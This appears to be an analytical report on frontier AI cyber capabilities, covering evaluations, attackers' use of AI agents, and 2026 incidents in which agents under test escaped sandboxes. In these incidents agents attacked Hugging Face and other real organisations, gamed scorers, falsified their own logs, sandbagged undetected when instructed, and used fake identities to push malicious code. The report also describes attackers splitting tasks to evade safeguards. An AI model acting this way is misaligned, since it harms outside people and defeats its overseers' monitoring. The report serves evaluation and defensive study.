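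Irregular does not define "fully hardened", but one of its examples suggests a high standard. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and used it to run its own code. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for this challenge and notes that a complete attack on an ordinary installation would also need to escape it. If "fully hardened" means that every normal protection is on, Zero Energy might not qualify either, because one Windows protection was off and the updates were old.

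OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with Irregular's. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in expert-led assessments the model could run code of its choice in hardened browsers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in one case the model also escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The experts may have chosen different targets from Irregular's, allowed more attempts or given more help.

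The word "hardened" matters because one of OpenAI's criteria for its "Critical" level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI's result supports the view that GPT-6 Astra meets this criterion, but someone who read "hardened" more strictly could accept the result and still disagree. A published list of the protections that were on and off during each test would help readers judge this better than the word "hardened" alone.

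### When a model gets full marks

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. ExploitBench reached this point within four months of its publication.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, the agent receives the official fix, which reveals where the problem was, and has 300 turns to build a working attack. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Automatic checks record up to 16 levels of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

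In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models in the study, only GPT-5.5 reached it, on one flaw and only when running in OpenAI's own agent software. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The scoring may not be exactly the same, but the change is large either way.

A perfect score may also partly reflect memory. The flaws were already public, and Lee and Brumley published their test environments along with transcripts of the public models' attempts, all of which could end up in a later model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it. The results table in OpenAI's announcement gives both figures:

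| Version of ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 100.0% | 1.3 |
| June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 7.1 |
| June–August 2026, with fewer limits on Sol | 11.5% | 39.0% | 3.4 |

The two models look fairly close on the original version, but GPT-6 Astra does at least three times as well on the new one. It also found and used two zero-days during this test, which the score does not reflect.

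The drop from 100% to 39% does not measure how much GPT-6 Astra had memorised. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow a full attack under the test's conditions, so 100% may be impossible. The new version also includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, which may be harder to attack. The sample is also small. A model that succeeded on 8 of 20 flaws could have a true success rate between about 19% and 64%.

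According to OpenAI, Lee and Brumley's turn limit roughly halved Sol's score on the new flaws. Lee and Brumley capped turns because they considered time and cost limits unfair to some models. They point out that in *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities, some models took about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. ExploitGym is still far from saturated, with GPT-6 Astra at 42.4%.

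Zero Energy is also saturated for the two Astra models, whose results AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Why failure is weak evidence of safety

Tests can make an agent look less dangerous than it is, and the best-documented cause is a small token budget. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Better software around the model or a person steering it could also have helped. AISI did not measure how much these models could help a human attacker. A skilled criminal working with an agent may therefore be more dangerous than either the range results or the criminal's past record suggests.

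Results over a range of budgets are more informative than a single score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports such results for The Last Ones, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, by dividing its 32 steps into nine milestones and recording when an agent reaches each one. If progress is still rising at the largest budget, the agent has not reached its limit.

A result can also go out of date if the developer keeps training the model, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI published the model's safety report. Such a short gap makes the result less likely to be out of date, but leaves little time to act on it before release.

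More troublingly, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

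When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sandbag without being caught. This does not show that it would do so uninstructed. But OpenAI found that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so reading that reasoning, one of the main ways to detect sandbagging, has become less reliable.

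An agent that fails a cyber range may be deliberately performing below its ability, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging cannot help an agent solve a range, so it is mainly a reason to doubt low scores, such as those a developer might cite to justify a release with fewer protections.

High scores have a different weakness, because agents can cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent might, for example, find the answer through a fault in the test instead of doing the task. It is especially hard to tell whether an agent cheated on Zero Energy, because the designers had no intended route to compare with the agent's. The router error gave the agents an unplanned shortcut, but the range was meant to test whether agents could find such shortcuts. Reading the records of each run is the only way to judge how much of a success would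 carry over to a real network.

### Tests that take months to build

If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, then over the five months that Zero Energy took to build it grows by a factor of

2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1

A cyber range that is slightly too hard for current models when its designers start work is likely to be solvable by the time they finish. To stay useful, it has to be much harder than current models can manage.

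Suppose a range demands F times the time horizon of the best model on the day work begins, and that models solve it once their horizon has grown by that factor. With a doubling time of d months and five months of building, it stays unsolved after opening for

L = d × log₂(F) − 5 months

| How far beyond the best model (F) | Months unsolved, if d is 8 | Months unsolved, if d is 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
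| 2 times | 3.0 | none |
| 4 times | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| 8 times | 19.0 | 9.1 |
| 16 times | 27.0 | 13.8 |

Designers who relied on AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months would expect a range four times beyond the best model to last most of a year, but at the February rate it would last just over four months.

The calculation is rough because AISI measures time horizons on short tasks, not on whole ranges. The margin needed is probably larger than the table suggests, because the strongest models since February have exceeded the 4.7-month trend. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

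Interruptions in testing add to the problem. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the August incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. At the February rate, the time horizon grows by about 16% a month, including months without tests.

Testers can shorten the delay by using targets that other people keep up to date. OpenAI built its second ExploitBench from flaws less than about three months old, and FrontierCyber uses current commercial products, which their makers have their own reasons to keep improving. But these tests cover only parts of an intrusion, and somebody still has to build a network to test a whole one.

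Zero Energy remains useful for testing weaker models. AISI plans to run other developers' models on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that even a highly capable model may not solve it. The range could be especially informative for open-weight models, because attackers can remove their safeguards.

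## What have attackers done with AI agents?

Criminals and state-backed spies have used AI agents to break into real organisations since at least mid-2025. Their attacks faced obstacles that AISI's ranges left out, including safeguards and working security teams. The record is patchy because most of the detail comes from one developer, Anthropic, and few official statistics count attacks involving AI separately.

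### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it secret. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

The criminal gave the agent a file of preferred methods and falsely told it that the work was authorised security testing. The agent searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords inside victims' networks and copied out data. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say how many victims paid.

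It is hard to tell from Anthropic's descriptions how independent this agent was. In August, Anthropic wrote that the agent had made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Three months later, comparing the case with a newer one, Anthropic wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop". Both can be true, since a person can direct an operation and leave many choices to the agent.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms, and their software split each attack into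 small tasks that looked legitimate individually. A safeguard that judges single requests will tend to miss this, though the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

From the speed, volume and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gives typical times for two parts of the operation:

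| Part of the operation | Agent's time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In both rows, the human operators accounted for between 1% and 14% of the working time. They made the decisions to go further in those few minutes, so they kept much more control than their share of the time suggests.

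The agent also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its claims, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some researchers urged caution about the report because outsiders had validated little of it, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file names that defenders can look for in their own systems. Other security teams therefore had little evidence to check the attribution, and nobody outside the company could recalculate the 80–90% estimate because it rests on Anthropic's private records.

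### The operations Anthropic disrupted in 2026

Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic concluded that "orchestration", meaning how users organise the work of agents, now distinguishes the most dangerous users more than their own technical skill does.

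Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives examples from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose methods fit Russian state espionage, used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to slow attackers by publishing new ways to detect their tools, because writing replacements took skilled work. Anthropic argues that automating this process could, at least in theory, let attackers replace their tools faster than defenders can respond.

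Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data for ransom, used agents mainly for speed. In one attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, one of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates kept agents searching for software flaws around the clock. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month on other people's API keys. An API key is a code that lets a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense.

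The totals that Anthropic reports for these cases and the earlier ones measure different things:

| Operation | Organisations | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 | Possibly affected |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, 2025 | About 30 | Targeted, with a handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | More than 20 | Included in plans, reconnaissance or live attacks |
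| Chinese-speaking group with students, 2026 | About 50 | Targeted |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | 42 | Targeted, with access gained to at least 14 |

The activist's results are the easiest to interpret. The activist got into a third of the 42 organisations on a list, which is a high rate for someone working alone, although the list may have included a disproportionate number of organisations that looked easy to enter.

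In all these operations, people still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. An agent's autonomy is therefore a poor indicator of how much harm an attack does. It mainly affects how many attacks one person can run at once.

Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its Mythos or Fable models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones, so the attackers did this damage with models that either could not finish that range or finished it only after Mythos Preview did. A model that can't complete such an attack alone can still be useful to a criminal who can step in when it gets stuck.

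### What a developer can see

An AI developer can read the attacker's instructions and the agent's commands, whereas the victim may see only unusual traffic. But the developer can do this only for its own models. If an attacker plans with Claude and then switches to an open-weight model, Anthropic can't see the rest of the operation. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. It suggested that the case probably reflected how other leading models behave, which is a reasonable guess but can't be confirmed from Claude's records.

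Stolen API keys also make attackers harder to identify, because their requests appear to come from the key's legitimate owner. The French-speaking activist deliberately mixed malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic.

Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish. It describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company gives no overall figures for the scale of misuse. Without them, a longer list of cases could mean that misuse has grown, that detection has improved, or that Claude has more users. The September report does include indicators of compromise, so other security teams can check parts of it, which they could not do with the November 2025 report.

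Every published case is one that Anthropic caught, so if the most careful attackers are the hardest to catch, the reports will make attackers in general look less careful than they are.

### A trial with less skilled people

Anthropic concluded in September that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Individual cases cannot establish this, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without AI. A randomised trial can make that comparison, and RAND ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

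The trial had 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical skills, and did not aim to study expert attackers. Half had access to AI. Participants attempted exercises in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, including three complete attack chains. The AI models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

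AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them at every step.

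A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If each group had 40 novices, for example, and about half of them completed the chain, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 points, so an 18-point gain would not be statistically significant even if it were real. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

It also shows that safeguards slowed people down without stopping them. Half of the participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

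The extortionist of August 2025 used a model from roughly the same period as those in the trial, but did far better than most of the trial's novices. This is probably partly because the criminal gave the agent preferred methods, which suggests some prior knowledge. The criminal could also pick the weakest of thousands of possible targets, while the trial's participants had to solve the exercises they were given.

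RAND's own trial therefore provides only limited support for its earlier argument that beginners need much less skill when they use agents. But the trial tested models from 2025, so its results may understate how much newer models help beginners.

### Warnings in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, British officials reported no surge in attacks to match the growth in AI capability. In the spring, the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, about the same as in the previous October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

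On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks could come within months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

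These statements are compatible because attackers who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-assisted attacks even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC may also have learned of some September attacks only later. "Marked rise" is a description, not a figure, so we can't tell from it how much of the change was additional crime.

The NCSC identified Artex as the tool attracting the most attention. Artex is software that connects a language model to hacking tools and coordinates several agents. Its developer published it openly in the summer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and removed it in October, but other people had copies by then. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports the FBI's finding that some intrusions went from first targeting to high-level permissions in under three hours. The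 FBI also said that Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but it offered no comparison with a control group.

Most of the numbers in the warnings about Artex come from the FBI's alert of 13 November, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. The larger count of consoles, the screens used to control the software, comes from ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

| Figure | What it measures | AI's role |
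|---|---|---|
| About 67,000 people in South Korea | People whose data attackers took from financial institutions | The FBI attributes the attacks to Artex |
| More than 2,250 customer systems linked to the backup service ConnectWise | Attempted sign-ins, not confirmed break-ins | The FBI attributes the campaign to Artex |
| More than 1,600 Artex consoles | Installations visible from the internet in early November | Shows how far the tool has spread, not how many attacks occurred |
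| 8,427 Artex consoles | Installations seen at any time between June and 24 November | The same, and some belong to researchers and legitimate testers |

About 90% of the 8,427 consoles first appeared after the developer withdrew the software.

Attackers also used Artex against Japanese financial institutions, and the attacks caused national scandals in both Japan and South Korea, as Greig reports.

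On 5 December the FBI extended its warning from Artex to AI frameworks in general. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for AI because a presidential order requires the term. It says the campaigns have been under way since at least October and lists government and law enforcement among the targets. The FBI looks for signs such as very fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. These are good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence that a language model made the decisions, because ordinary attack software can also be fast. Traces of the name "artex" are more specific, though an attacker can remove them.

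The FBI gave no count of incidents. It also announced no arrests and did not name those responsible, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

With so few figures, people may blame AI for any large failure. In November, outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic and several banks in the same week that the FBI issued its first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence connecting the outages to the alert.

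Public databases do not yet hold enough data on attacks to measure misuse of AI agents. According to Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded only 30 incidents since 2022 by early October, and these include accidental file deletions and agents acting without a human attacker.

### Faster versions of old attacks, or new ones?

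Most of this evidence suggests that AI has made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC said that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Anthropic likewise found that the attacks in its cases relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and wrote that the change was in the economics.

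There is some evidence on the other side. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, to get into at least four sites. The group with the students found several zero-days in a security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. But attackers have used previously unknown flaws like these for decades, and agents only made them quicker to find.

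Attacks on AI systems themselves are more likely to be new. One Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then handed over the vendor's API keys. The same person attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model. Greig reports that Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal access to AI models, then used that access to search for more keys. Criminals have long used stolen computers to attack others, but here they stole access to an agent that could carry out the next theft.

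Lower costs can also change who gets attacked. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, it pays only when the victim is worth more than

V = C / p

Suppose an attack by skilled people costs $5,000 and works one time in ten. It is then worth making only against victims who would yield more than $50,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that cost and the same success rate, the threshold falls to $1,680. Small firms, schools and charities that were not worth a criminal's time could become targets without any new technique. Anthropic likewise writes that cheaper attacks make "previously marginal targets viable".

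The leading developers have the least influence over the cheapest attacks. When the FBI examined Artex installations controlled by attackers, it found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable, inexpensive and do not visibly resist when a user presents an attack as a security test. Restrictions on Claude Mythos or GPT-6.2 Astra do not affect an attacker who finds DeepSeek Flash good enough, and the attack will not appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records.

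## What happened when agents under test broke into real organisations?

In the attacks by criminals and spies, a person chose the victims. In 2026, agents also broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack, during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Agents in AISI's tests also targeted real people, though AISI found no resulting harm. The largest case was an attack on Hugging Face in July by hundreds of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until a week after the attack ended.

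### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities, in a sandbox without direct internet access. They could install software packages from an internal store that OpenAI ran for them, and because they all shared this store, it also gave them a way to communicate. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes there to ask for files that they needed and could not reach. By 26 May some had used the store to get onto the internet, and around then one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed both kinds of activity. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets out what followed:

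| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who trace the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks the store offline |
| 5–6 July | Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the store and block the routes they have found |
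| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its own systems |
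| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack and informs the company |

Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's dataset service, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrative access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

On 27 June the staff identified what the agents were doing, including their use of the store as a message board, but let the test continue. Stopping that test alone would not have prevented the attack, which came from new runs that OpenAI began launching on 7 July, so the decision to resume testing mattered at least as much as the decision to let the first test continue. When it resumed testing, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the store, but it had fixed only the weaknesses it had found. The agents found another way out within about a day.

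OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events look less unexpected given its own timeline, in which agents had used the same store to reach the internet six weeks earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that by early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the importance of the message board.

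The 19 July alert had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face's investigators had meanwhile found the address of OpenAI's package store, so they might have made the connection themselves.

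### What the agents were trying to do

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

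OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but differ on why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. They still looked for ways to fool the scorer because they expected it to read their records and reject any code obtained by a shortcut, a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

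METR's account better explains why agents that already had the codes kept searching. But it is not certain, because the investigators could not read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves and left much of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR warns that these agents often adopted the point of view of the ones they were studying.

Each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw in its target and told that other approaches would fail. METR found that the agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

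Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30–40%. Cheating may help explain the gap, because OpenAI counted tasks as solved without checking how an agent had obtained its code.

The agents also learned to falsify their own records. METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all in small trials. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems inconsistent with METR's finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts, so a careful monitor could have caught them.

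### The safeguards that were missing

To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI, as testers often do, left out several protections that are in place when customers use them. These were filters that block dangerous cyber work, standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and a mode called auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

OpenAI believes the protections on its products would have caught the activity. Its filters flag ExploitGym work as high-risk. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The agent software and standing instructions from its coding product reduced the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its level in the test.

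The filter result is of little help to testers, because a filter that flags the whole exercise cannot distinguish the permitted attack from the forbidden one. The other two results are more useful. A tester could, in principle, let an agent attack its assigned target while a second model monitors it for attempts to reach other systems.

During the test, OpenAI relied on isolation instead, which failed in several places. Agents took control of the machine hosting their sandbox, and when the network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet, it went through the package store. The store had a legitimate purpose, but it connected agents that were supposed to be separate and could reach places the agents could not.

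OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research tests. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert might not have stopped them, given what happened on 27 June. OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

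### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found in 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

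All four incidents occurred in exercises built by Irregular, the testing company. Each agent had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a piece of secret data. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the data from its target, then found a real company with almost the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company. In the most aggressive of these, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
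- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for programs in the Python language. Fifteen outside systems ran it, apparently all belonging to security firms that test new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
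- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented this. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment means whether the model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September after a deeper study, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, and for recklessness, in which it pursues a task even when this could cause harm.

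The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the system was real. The model explained away much of the remaining evidence, at one point calling the internet a "very elaborate" simulation.

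Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge this, but no less likely to continue. Telling the model explicitly that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three steps earlier. A rule given at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore lose its effect.

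Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Showing it a record of the company's long-standing web address made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the rate at which it engaged with that system from 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The two models need different remedies, since Opus 4.7 was mistaken about what it was permitted to do and changed its behaviour when corrected.

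In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that the research model stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time, so it had probably stopped by luck in the original run.

### AISI's test

In late July AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's own cases, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters.

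In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

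Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs. If the ten runs containing these actions had been distributed at random among all 78 runs, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only about 2% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a difference between the models, because the runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used.

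Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped every run within an hour.

The exercise contributed to the problem. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI also had not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave outside people alone. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

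### Google, Meta and an Australian government website

Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), and CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in a test run when it gained unauthorised access to a government website for Medicare statistics, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had accessed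 personal details. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said other government systems might also have been affected, according to *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (The Queenslander, 2026).

The Medicare breach appears to have done little damage, but it is important because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Anthropic considers the misconduct in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where people do not instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach suggests that other developers' agents, at least, can overreach without such an instruction.

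### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Agents | What the instructions said | Evidence that the target was real | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, attacking Hugging Face | Use one specified flaw | Strong, and agents recognised the attack as out of scope | Hugging Face cut them off by the third day. OpenAI's alert came on the ninth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet access, no limits on targets | Recognised as real, but assumed to be part of the exercise | Anthropic, within four months |
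| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | The same | Strong, but the model explained it away | Anthropic, within four months |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | Mixed at first. The model stopped when it became clear | Anthropic, within four months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | The same | Rarely considered | Anthropic, after about seven months |
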